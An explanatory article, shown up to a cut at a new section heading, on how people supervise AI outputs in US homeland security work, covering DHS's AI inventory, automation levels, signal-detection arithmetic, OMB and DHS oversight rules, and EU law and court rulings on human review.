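# Human supervision of AI systems in homeland security operations

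## What does it mean to supervise an AI output in homeland security work?

Homeland security means protecting a country's borders, transport, networks and population against attack, smuggling, unlawful entry and disaster. In the United States, most of this work falls to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The cover of the *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists the department's fields as disaster response, immigration, customs, transportation security, border security and cybersecurity. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers and their bags. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects travellers and goods and patrols the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people, and its investigative arm,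 Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), builds criminal cases. Europe has no single counterpart; national border guards, police forces and airport operators divide the work, partly under EU rules.

Staff in homeland security agencies increasingly act on the outputs of artificial intelligence, which an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to call "Super Intelligence". The operator is the person who receives an AI output during an operation and decides what to do about it. Supervision, in a stricter sense than the everyday one, means checking these outputs with the knowledge, time and authority to reject them or stop the system. An officer who presses "confirm" under every face match, with no second photograph to look at and no way to refuse, is not supervising in this sense.

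### The size of the DHS inventory

DHS publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, which an executive order first required in 2020 and a statute later made permanent. The latest full edition dates from January 28, 2026. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 listed uses, while MeriTalk counted 209 active ones. Retired entries probably explain most of the gap. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, active uses had grown nearly 37% since July 2025. Earlier FedScoop coverage reported 158 active uses for December 2024 and 67 for the year before.

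DHS revised the inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported four retirements and one deleted entry, but no new total. In November, FedScoop's *Homeland Security Investigations needs auditable AI, official says* still used the inventory to count HSI's tools, so the January figures remain the best available.

These figures are still rough. They count "use cases", each roughly one tool used for one purpose by one agency, and don't show how often anyone uses the tool. Hendrix (2026) pointed out in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that one face-matching app has two entries because CBP runs it and ICE has access to it. Omissions have been larger than such double entries. ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit described by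 Lawfare, but the public inventory listed 23. The department's inspector general separately found 66 uses that DHS had at first left out of its mandatory reporting. Some of the growth since then may therefore reflect more complete reporting.

### Five kinds of output

A baggage scanner and a chatbot each count as one entry in the inventory, but the operator has to check very different things when using them.

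An alarm singles out one item for attention. At an airport checkpoint, detection software can mark a suspicious region of a bag's X-ray image, and a screener then decides whether to clear the bag or have someone open it. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* (Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel, 2013) describes screening as visual inspection by trained officers, who make the final decision. Automatic marking keeps that arrangement and adds a second detector. The absence of a mark is also an output, but it is easy to forget because nothing appears on the screen for the officer to check.

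A match is an output about identity, and the operator's task depends on the type of search that produced it. In one-to-one matching, software compares a face with one claimed identity, such as the photograph in a passport. An officer at a passport desk therefore has a document, a person and a claim to test. In one-to-many matching, software searches for the face among many stored ones, as it may when an agent photographs a stranger in the street. Mobile Fortify, a phone app in use at ICE and CBP since May 2025, compares faces and fingerprints with agency records. After a database search, the officer may have only a candidate, and the person photographed may not be in any database.

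A score places a case on a scale. From February 2019, ICE used a tool called the Hurricane Score to rate people from one to five while they lived in the community and their immigration cases were pending. A higher number meant the person was more likely to abscond. ICE had retired the tool by July 2026. Officers could weigh the score together with other information, but a score of four has no practical meaning until somebody decides what should happen to people who receive it.

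A ranked lead points the operator to a person or place to look at next. ICE's ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir, extracts addresses from records such as warrants. Hendrix, relying on a user guide obtained by the news site 404 Media, described a map of potential deportation targets with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. Officers can use the score to prioritize addresses. An officer who read it as the strength of the case against the person would be mistaken, and better address data would not correct that error, because the score concerns where the person lives.

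Generated text is the newest of the five types of output. ICE uses commercial large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to review, categorise and translate tips from the public. A screener can compare a mark on an X-ray image with the image beneath it, but someone reading a summary has to go back to the original tip to see what the model left out, which takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

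The boundaries between scores, alarms and matches are not sharp. Most alarms begin as a score inside the software and appear when that score passes a cut-off that an engineer or an agency has chosen. Face matches usually work the same way, with a similarity score and a cut-off. An operator who sees only the alarm or the name may not know that anyone chose a cut-off, let alone where it lies.

### Stages and levels of automation

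The form of an output also doesn't show how much of the job the machine has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary for this, dividing the functions a machine can perform into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, recommending or selecting a decision, and acting on it. A camera tower on the border gathers information, and software that picks out probable people in the tower's images analyses it. A tool that proposes which address to visit recommends a decision, and a network defence system acts on one when it blocks a suspicious connection by itself.

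At each stage the degree of automation can run from none to complete. Parasuraman and colleagues set out a ten-level scale, which is easiest to follow with a single suspicious bag on a conveyor:

- At level 1 the screener works without help. At levels 2 to 4 the software presents options, beginning with the full set and ending with a single suggestion.
- At level 5 the software diverts the bag if the screener approves.
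- At level 6 it diverts the bag unless the screener cancels within a set time.
- At level 7 it diverts the bag and then informs the screener.
- At levels 8 to 10 the screener learns of the diversion only on request, then only if the software is set to report it, and at the top level has no part in the matter.

Other versions have fewer steps, such as the eight-step one in PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers. All of them separate the levels where the machine needs a person's approval to act from those where it acts unless a person stops it. A distracted screener therefore holds up the bag at level 5 but lets the machine's choice go through at level 6, even if the software and its accuracy are the same.

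The same system can be high on the scale at one stage and low at another. For example, the border towers that Anduril makes for CBP scan the landscape and identify probable people with hardly any human involvement, but agents still decide what to do about an alert. In its inventory, DHS said the software "merely alerts" to things it was trained to detect. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, objected that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts in practice determine where they go. Froude works for an advocacy group, Democracy Forward, and was arguing that the tower belongs in the federal "high-impact" category for AI with significant effects on rights or safety. The alerts direct agents' movements whether or not the tower belongs in that category. Agents can check an alert by looking at the picture or driving out, but nobody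 can do the same for the stretches of desert that produced no alert.

The usual definition of automation also fits some of these uses badly. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device independently doing something that a human formerly did. MeriTalk's *AI is Saving Federal Agents Months of Work, DHS Official Says* reports on an investigation involving terabytes of financial records, which HSI official Peter Hatch described in November 2026. The team used AI to organise the records in three days and map transactions. One member guessed that the job would once have taken three months; the team's boss said they would not have tried it. When nobody did the work before, there is no human result to compare with the AI's. Investigators could verify the mapped transactions by hand, but they had no practical way to go through everything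 left off the map.

To decide how far to automate each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging a design first by how it affects its operators' mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors were secondary criteria. They put the effects on people first because automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. A screener who used to search whole images and now mostly judges marked regions has a different job, and may be better or worse at it.

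### Approving, watching and reviewing

People describe very different arrangements as having "a human in the loop". In homeland security work it helps to keep three supervisory roles apart.

An operator can supervise an AI system by approving each output before anyone acts on it. Nobody opens a flagged bag or stops a flagged traveller until the operator approves. This gives the most control over each case, but it requires a human decision every time. If cases arrive faster than the operator can examine them, either the queue grows or the operator examines each case less thoroughly.

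An operator can supervise a system by letting it run and intervening when something goes wrong. Supervision of ICE's live translation tool for immigration interviews comes close to this. An officer can hardly approve every sentence before hearing it, but can stop the interview and call an interpreter. The officer has to notice the error first, and one who does not speak the other language will catch a translation that makes no sense but miss one that is fluent and wrong.

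A reviewer looks at outputs and decisions afterwards. They can find patterns that are invisible in single cases, have a faulty tool withdrawn and sometimes reverse a decision, but they cannot undo a search that has already taken place. This role matters particularly to HSI because its work ends up in court. According to FedScoop, Hatch told a conference in November 2026 that AI inputs and outputs are subject to discovery, the process by which the defence obtains evidence before trial. HSI therefore looks for tools whose outputs its staff can audit and trace to source documents, which helps the investigator who approves an output as much as the lawyer who later questions it.

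Engineers call the broader activity "supervisory control". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, part of a study of military AI, traces the term's use in engineering to work from the 1970s. In supervisory control, the human sets the goals, monitors whether the system is behaving normally, and diagnoses the problem and intervenes when it is not. The study's committee liked to think of people and AI as teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whom it cites, preferred words such as "supertools" because he thought talk of teammates misleads users about what the system can do. Both sides put the human in charge, so the dispute matters less for supervision than one might expect.

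The same chapter reports a NATO working group's five preconditions for being in charge of a system. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The officer who can only press "confirm" lacks the first two. The interviewing officer who doesn't know the other language has a stop button but lacks enough understanding of the situation.

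The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a similar list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). According to a digest by the law firm Fox Rothschild, *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), the EDPS's conditions include the power to override the system, access to the relevant information, expertise, and the authority to act without fear of repercussions. The employer has to provide the last condition, because a screener whose manager treats every overruled alarm as an offence lacks it however good the software is. A later checklist, EDPS (2026), adds that the effort should be in proportion to the risk, with more formal and robust checks where an error could seriously harm people.

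Rules that only require a person somewhere in the process leave most of this undefined. DHS policy forbids arrests, searches and certain other measures based solely on AI output. This sole-basis rule survived the September 2026 revision described in MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But an officer can satisfy such a rule whether they check the output well or poorly.

### Hits, misses and base rates

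Telling good checking from poor requires counting two kinds of error. Suppose a screener looks at 100 X-ray images, of which 10 contain a threat. These numbers are invented, because real ones are hard to find. Mendes and colleagues, who tested certified screeners at a European airport, left the absolute scores out of their paper for security reasons.

| | Threat in the bag | No threat in the bag | Total |
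|---|---|---|---|
| Screener answers "threat" | 8 hits | 9 false alarms | 17 |
| Screener answers "no threat" | 2 misses | 81 correct rejections | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A hit is a threat that the screener flags, a miss is a threat the screener does not flag, and a false alarm is a harmless bag the screener flags. The screener flags 8 of the 10 threats, a hit rate of 80%, and 9 of the 90 harmless bags, a false alarm rate of 10%. The screener therefore judges 89 of the 100 bags correctly, one fewer than a person who answered "no threat" every time without looking.

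Signal detection theory, the standard tool for such tables, avoids this problem by separating sensitivity from the criterion, which a plain percentage mixes together. It assumes that each image gives the observer some amount of evidence for a threat. Images with threats give more on average, but the bell curves for threat and harmless images overlap, so some harmless bags look worse than some dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures how well a person or machine tells threats from harmless cases, regardless of any bias towards one answer. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying "threat".

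Both follow from the table. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

and the criterion is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] = 0.22.

A d′ of zero would be guessing. A positive c means that the screener leans towards "no threat".

Now suppose that a manager, worried about the two misses, asks the screener to be more careful. The screener flags anything doubtful, and the next 100 images produce 9 hits, 1 miss, 18 false alarms and 72 correct rejections. The hit rate has risen to 90%, but d′ is still 2.12, so the screener is no better at telling threats from harmless items. Only the criterion has changed, from 0.22 to −0.22, resulting in one extra hit and nine extra bag searches. The extra searches may be worthwhile to find a bomb but not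 to find a bottle of water. A report that mentioned only the higher hit rate would make this choice about which errors to accept look like an improvement in skill.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats, or real impostors where the task is matching faces. In the table it is 10%, far higher than at any actual checkpoint. If the same 10 threats were hidden among 100,000 images, the original screener, with the same 80% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, would still have 8 hits and 2 misses but would now raise 9,999 false alarms. The share of "threat" answers that are correct would fall from nearly half to about one in 1,250, solely because threats are rarer. The same arithmetic applies to software, so a detector with impressive test results can still produce alarms that are nearly always false.

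When a person works with an AI aid, there are three such tables: one for the software alone, one for the person alone, and one for the person's final decisions after seeing the output. The last shows aided performance, which is what matters to the passengers. It can't be calculated from the other two by any simple rule, because it depends on when the person accepts the software's output. Generated text fits this scheme less well. An omitted fact can count as a miss and an invented one as a false alarm, but a summary has no fixed number of places where a fact could have been omitted.

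### One screener's shift

Some everyday words have narrower meanings when they describe whether a person goes along with a machine. One example of such a person is a screener using a scanner whose software draws a box around anything suspicious.

Compliance means acting when the machine raises an alarm, as when a screener sends a rucksack for a search because the machine has marked it with a box. Reliance means holding back when the machine raises no alarm, as when the screener lets an unmarked bag through after a brief look. (In a wider sense, reliance also means following the machine's output whatever it is.) Compliance can fall while reliance stays the same. For example, after a run of boxes around water bottles, the screener might begin to wave marked bags through while still giving unmarked ones only a glance.

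Trust is the screener's attitude that the machine will help in an uncertain situation. One learns about trust by asking screeners and about reliance by watching what they do, and the two can differ. A screener who thinks little of the software may still send every marked bag for a search because the rules demand it. Another who thinks highly of it may still search each image thoroughly out of habit.

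Around half past seven, the queue reaches the doors. The screener has a few seconds for each image, a colleague is asking about a tray, and the bags are fuller than they were at five. Workload is the demand these conditions place on the screener's limited attention and time. Part of it comes from the images. Mendes and colleagues name three things that make a threat harder to see: its angle, the objects on top of it, and the number and variety of other items in the bag. The software can reduce the workload by narrowing the search, but it can also add to it because the screener has to judge each box it draws.

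Under this pressure, the screener stops examining unmarked bags. If the software misses two threats in ten, both get through, even if a careful search would have caught them. This is overreliance, which means following the software more than its accuracy warrants. A single missed threat does not prove overreliance, because a screener can search an unmarked image carefully and still fail to see a well-hidden blade. It is also not overreliance to nearly always follow software that is nearly always right about cases the screener could not judge any better. To identify overreliance, one has to know how accurate the software is on that type of bag and how well the screener could have done without it.

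The screener's opinion of the software may not have changed between five o'clock and half past seven. Hornbæk's textbook *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* notes that people's decision to use automation depends on how accurate they believe it is and how easy the task is to do by hand. By half past seven, the task had become much harder to do by hand. A questionnaire about trust at the end of the shift could easily miss that, but a record of how long each unmarked image stayed on the screen would probably show it.

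## What do the rules require of the human reviewer?

Two documents contain most of what US policy requires of people who check AI outputs at DHS. The first is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually cited as M-25-21, which binds nearly all federal agencies. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The second is Directive 139-08, which DHS issued in January 2025 and revised in September 2026. Both put their duties mainly on the agency, and it takes some work to find out what they mean for an officer looking at a face match on a phone.

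### The budget office's minimum practices

M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain listed purposes are high-impact. Much of the list is everyday homeland security work, including identifying suspects, detecting weapons, biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals, and translation during an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

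For uses that stay in the category, several of the minimum practices concern people:

- Operators must receive enough periodic training, assessment and oversight to interpret the output, act on it and manage its risks. The training should be specific to the system and to how the agency uses it.
- The agency must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases".
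- The system must have a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, where this is practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices.
- People affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

The requirement of "suitable" oversight is the vaguest of these and applies most directly to the reviewer. The NATO working group's preconditions for being in charge of a system included understanding and time to look at the case. Training can supply the understanding, but M-25-21 has no requirement for how much time an operator gets. Oversight also does not have to mean approving each output. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person. The agency must then find another suitable form of oversight.

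The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. It also exempts small, temporary pilot programs, though agencies should still apply the practices to them where practicable. Under another footnote, the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a traveller whom an officer detained because of a wrong match could not sue based on the training requirement alone. The main sanction is that an agency must stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply.

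### The sole-basis rule, tried on a face match

Directive 139-08 bars staff from using AI outputs as the sole basis for certain enforcement and benefits decisions, a rule with no counterpart in M-25-21. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the 2025 version applied the rule to law enforcement actions, civil enforcement actions and the denial of government benefits. MeriTalk described the rule in the 2026 revision as covering arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties and denials of benefits.

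Suppose an officer photographs a man in the street, and an app returns a name with a deportation order attached. The officer compares the stored photograph with the man, sees a resemblance and arrests him. On a natural reading, this arrest does not rest on AI output alone, because the officer also compared the faces. But the software picked that photograph because it resembles the man. A wrong match from a large database will usually look like him too, so a glance is least reliable when the software is wrong. The deportation order doesn't help confirm the match, because it applies to the man only if he is the person in the record.

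The officer's glance may add little accuracy. In a hypothetical example, the app returns 1,000 candidates, of whom 900 are the right person. The officer answers "same person" for 95% of the right candidates and 70% of the wrong ones, and so accepts 855 right matches and 70 wrong ones. The share of matches that are correct rises from 90% to about 92%.

Suppose the officer asks for the man's date of birth before opening the record. If 90% of the right people give the recorded date, and one in a thousand of the wrong people does so by chance, the officer accepts 810 right matches and, on average, 0.1 wrong ones. A mismatch would not clear anyone, because people can lie about their date of birth. Both procedures appear to satisfy the rule, but the question is a far better check on a positive match than the glance, and it takes a few seconds.

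The words "sole basis" leave open whether the second basis has to be independent of the output, how strong it has to be, and whether the officer needs it before acting. ICE described a more demanding practice in a 2020 privacy assessment, reported by the trade news site Biometric Update. Its investigators treated face matches as leads, and were to exhaust biographical and other methods of investigation and record this in the case management system. That procedure suits a criminal investigation lasting weeks better than a stop in the street. In 2023 DHS announced that human analysts would manually review face matches to ensure their accuracy, according to The Star's *US Homeland Security Department reveals new AI guardrails* (2023). This duty specifies what the reviewer should check, which a ban on relying solely on the output does not.

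The 2026 revision also clarified that using AI for support functions such as translation or transcription does not count as relying on it as the sole basis for action. This is reasonable for most documents, because translating them does not decide the case. It is harder to accept when an officer denies a benefit because of one interview answer that the officer knows only through machine translation. ICE's live translation tool for immigration interviews is in the high-impact category, so under M-25-21 the officer needs training and suitable oversight. But the clarified sole-basis rule would probably not stop the officer from acting on a fluent mistranslation.

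### The power to waive the prohibition

Since September 2026, the department's chief AI officer has been able to waive any requirement of the directive, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and document the technical and operational reasons. A waiver must also comply with law, regulation and government-wide policy, so constitutional limits on arrests and searches still apply.

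Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices. The officer can also do so without notifying Congress or the public, and the power has no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thought that a competent official could always put together a justification. Neither FedScoop nor MeriTalk reported an actual waiver.

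Under OMB's M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These duties apply to waivers of OMB's minimum practices. The sole-basis rule is DHS's own, so the department could apparently waive it without doing any of this.

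### When a reviewer becomes a reason for exemption

The revision also changed when DHS requires human oversight. The 2025 text required it for AI that affected rights or safety or was used in significant or final agency decisions. The 2026 text requires it for high-impact uses, which it defines by reference to M-25-21. Whether a tool requires human oversight therefore depends on how DHS classifies it, and DHS has often treated the presence of a human reviewer as a reason to leave a tool out of the stricter category.

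Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* found this reasoning in the December 2024 inventory, which used the categories "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" from an earlier OMB memorandum. DHS first presumed that every AI use connected with immigration affected rights, then dropped that presumption in many cases and ended with 39 uses in the two categories. It did not count software that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles at the border as rights-impacting, because an agent reviews the output before making a decision. On similar grounds, it excluded ICE tools that translate and extract information from phones and email. According to FedScoop, Homeland Security Investigations made the same argument under the newer memorandum, leaving some planned uses out of the high-impact category on the grounds that the outputs only support decisions and that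 staff review them before acting.

The reasoning is roughly that an officer looks at the output before anything happens, so the decision rests on the officer's judgement. On this view, the output is not a principal basis for the decision, and the use is therefore not high-impact.

Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action", so human review alone does not show that a use isn't high-impact. An agency can still claim that the output was a minor factor, whether or not anyone reviewed it. The investigators' justification is therefore half sound. That the output only supports a decision would be a relevant reason if true, but the fact that somebody reads it first proves very little about how much it affects the decision.

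The memorandum never defines "principal basis", which makes such claims hard to test. Just Security argued that "a" principal basis need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. A useful test is what the officer would have done without the output. By that test, a border tower's alerts look like a principal basis because, as Froude said, they determine where agents go. ELITE, the ICE tool that extracts addresses, is harder to classify. DHS presumed it to be high-impact and then determined that it was not, because its outputs are limited to address data. Officers could perhaps have found the same address in the same records by hand, only more slowly. But if they would never have reached that file without the tool, its output determined which home they visited.

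DHS can cite human review as a reason to classify a tool as not high-impact, which exempts the tool from the directive's human oversight requirement. The agency may well keep the reviewer, and the sole-basis rule still covers arrests and the other listed measures. But the oversight requirement would not stop a manager from cutting the review to save time, even though the review helped justify the exemption.

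### What the 2026 inventories recorded

DHS's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact and 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to FedScoop. Of the 97 uses that DHS either accepted as high-impact or had to justify excluding, it excluded nearly half. Nextgov found 86 uses in law enforcement, 35 of them high-impact. These proportions do not show whether any one classification was wrong, but Varoon Mathur, a former OMB adviser on AI, found the inventory jarring, citing how DHS had categorised risks and the lack of identified tactics for managing them.

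Some tools that DHS accepted as high-impact, including the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, were already in use without all the safeguards. In January, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or its procedures for monitoring harm, and it had no suitable fail-safe or appeal process. The man in the earlier example would have had no dedicated way to challenge the match.

M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices or safely stop using the tool. DHS posted its update in July. FedScoop described several changes that affect what outsiders can learn about human review:

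| AI use | Change in the July inventory | Explanation from DHS |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity tool for travellers | Downgraded from high-impact; safeguard entries erased | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database, for visa screening | Downgraded from high-impact | Works as an advanced search function; not a principal basis for decisions |
| ICE licence-plate capture | Moved back to pilot; safeguard entries deleted | None |
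| ICE live translation | Moved from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | Entry discloses vendor, risks and mitigations |
| TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool | Upgraded to high-impact | None for the upgrade, but entry describes safeguards |

The licence-plate entry is the hardest to reconcile with the memorandum. Pilots are exempt only if they are limited in scale and duration, and DHS itself gave September 2025 as the date this tool became operational. The deleted entries had all read "in-progress", so the public lost little information, but it no longer has any sign that ICE still means to finish the work.

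The loss was greater for CBP's traveller tool because, as Bowman noted, CBP had done the work and then removed the evidence of it. The officers may be as well trained as before, but nobody outside the agency can check. Three of the four tools that DHS retired had been high-impact: ICE's Hurricane Score, an ICE résumé screener and a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water. Those tools no longer need oversight, but FedScoop reported no reasons for their retirement that would help a reviewer of a similar tool.

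The late posting does not prove that DHS missed the April deadline for the safeguards themselves. M-25-21 required agencies to document their compliance and be ready to report it, and an agency could have done that without publishing the documents. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what was happening between April and July with tools that previously had no information listed about their safeguards. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

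### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that DHS did not verify whether its inventory correctly characterised each AI use. According to Seldon's *OIG*, the department's inspector general found a year later that neither DHS nor its agencies had a formal process for reviewing the accuracy of the AI data they reported. The inspector general made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). They included reassessing training and resources for AI oversight and, according to Biometric Update, having the privacy office formally track the reviews it requires. The inspector general's report predates both 2026 inventories, so it cannot show whether they were accurate, but it gives some reason not to take a completed inventory field as proof that a safeguard works.

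GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven law enforcement agencies in DHS and the Justice Department that used outside services to search for faces. All seven began using these services without requiring any training in face recognition. The six with usable data ran a combined total of about 60,000 searches before any training requirement existed. The FBI recommended training but did not enforce it, and 10 of the 196 staff with access had completed the course.

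Both DHS agencies that GAO had criticised over training then made changes. Since June 2024, Homeland Security Investigations has given accounts for the facial recognition service Clearview AI only to trained staff, with a yearly check. CBP's field operations office let its two services lapse and built a compulsory course on comparing faces and the difficulties involved. GAO closed its training recommendations, but one about outstanding privacy requirements was still open when DHS last reported on it in June 2025. Course completion is easy to audit, but GAO's figures do not measure whether trained staff can reject a convincing lookalike.

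GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024) looked at a wider set of surveillance technologies at CBP, ICE and the Secret Service. DHS was developing procedures to assess AI for bias but did not require this for all the technologies. The agencies' policies also did not always address key privacy protections. A published assessment informs the public about a safeguard, but employees need instructions for carrying it out. GAO made this point about policies, and it applies to human review too.

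More recent audits have mostly concerned data. In February 2026 the inspector general was examining how DHS collects, shares and secures biometric data for immigration enforcement, and had set no completion date, according to Federal News Network. The inspector general's office had lost roughly 100 staff since 2024. A September 2026 audit covered TSA's face-matching machines, and Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* reported that a contractor could extract passengers' identity photographs without the agency's knowledge. That is a serious failure to control the vendor, but it doesn't show how often checkpoint officers catch wrong matches.

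### Europe's more detailed instructions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to describing the reviewer's job. Providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in policing and border control, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also covers automation bias, which M-25-21 does not mention. Reviewers must be able to stay aware of this tendency to accept a machine's output in place of their own search and judgement.

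For remote biometric identification, such as one-to-many searches for faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. In the invented example, one officer accepted 70% of the wrong candidates. A second officer of the same ability would accept 70% of those, leaving 49% of the original wrong candidates, but only if the two made independent errors. Two people looking at the same close resemblance will tend to make the same mistake. Separate verification is important because a second officer who already knows the first one's answer may add almost nothing.

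The two-person rule has large exceptions. It does not cover one-to-one verification, such as at a passport gate. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the fields where homeland security agencies would use such systems. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these obligations, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest for this group of systems. The Act as adopted gives AI components already in service in the EU's large border and migration databases until the end of 2030 to comply.

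New York City police policy requires both peer review and a supervisor's approval before a face-recognition candidate goes to an investigator. But according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, a city watchdog found that about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having no supervisory review. The watchdog acknowledged that the written requirements were ambiguous. Other authorised units had not documented their peer reviews, so it was difficult to tell whether the reviews had taken place.

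In 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a system already in operation (case C-817/19). Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to national units, which automatically compare them with databases and with preset criteria for terrorism and serious crime. The court noted that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had shown at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing to be false positives. Such a high share is unsurprising when very few passengers are terrorists or serious criminals. The figure does not measure how many such people the system missed, and it is accurate only if the reviewers judged the flagged passengers correctly.

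The court upheld the directive but read it strictly. A person must individually review every positive match before the unit passes it on. National units must give their reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in the crimes concerned. The units must also document the review so that others can check its lawfulness. These duties are more specific than "not the sole basis" because they set out what the reviewer must decide and require a record of the review. Authorities that receive a match must, where appropriate, prefer the result of the human review to that of the machine. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because such systems are opaque and passengers could be unable to find out why they were flagged, and so unable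 to challenge it.

### Can a reviewer do the job, and who takes the blame?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green doubted that better wording would be enough. The 41 policies Green surveyed banned fully automated decisions, let people override the algorithm, or required "meaningful" human involvement. All three approaches assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors. Green argued that they mostly cannot, citing experimental evidence that includes studies in which people accepted wrong outputs. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool. DHS's use of human review to keep tools out of the high-impact category is a fairly clear example of what worried Green.

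The passenger-data figures are evidence against the most general version of this argument, because reviewers there rejected at least five alarms in six. Those reviewers worked away from the passenger and could consult other information, whereas an officer in the street may have only a face and a photograph that resembles it. It seems that people can do some versions of the job, but it is rarely clear from a legal text which version an agency has given them.

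Green would therefore require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify its use, produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, and let the public review both. M-25-21 partly meets this standard by requiring tests before deployment, an impact assessment and assessment of operators. But an agency could meet those requirements without ever including wrong matches in a test to see whether its officers notice them.

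Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. After an error, the nearest human takes the blame and the technology's reputation stays intact, even though that person had little control over what the system did. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The sole-basis rule could have the same effect in homeland security. If an arrest can never rest on the output alone, then a wrongful arrest is always officially the officer's own decision, even when the officer had four seconds to decide and a photograph of a near-double.

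The best reply is that a named reviewer is valuable even if they catch few errors. Someone has to be able to give reasons, answer questions under oath and reverse the decision. It is hard to appeal an unexplained score when no one is answerable for it. Homeland Security Investigations already works this way, since its investigators have to document their use of AI in building a case. The EU court requires records of each review for a similar purpose.

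I find this reply convincing as an argument for appeals, but it does not show that the original decisions will be more accurate, and an agency should not present it as evidence that they will be.

M-25-21 also doesn't require the officer to take the blame alone. It calls for the person who accepts the risk of using a tool to sign its impact assessment, and it encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the outcome of the mission. An inquiry into a wrongful arrest could then question the official who approved the app as well as the officer who used it. ICE officers had been using Mobile Fortify for about eight months when the January inventory showed that its impact assessment was still unfinished.

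## Does a person with an AI aid do better than either alone?

In most experiments where people see a machine's answer before deciding, they do better than they would without help but worse than the machine alone. A person and a machine together can, in principle, make fewer mistakes than the machine alone, and rules that require human review are based on the assumption that they do.

### What an ideal combination could achieve

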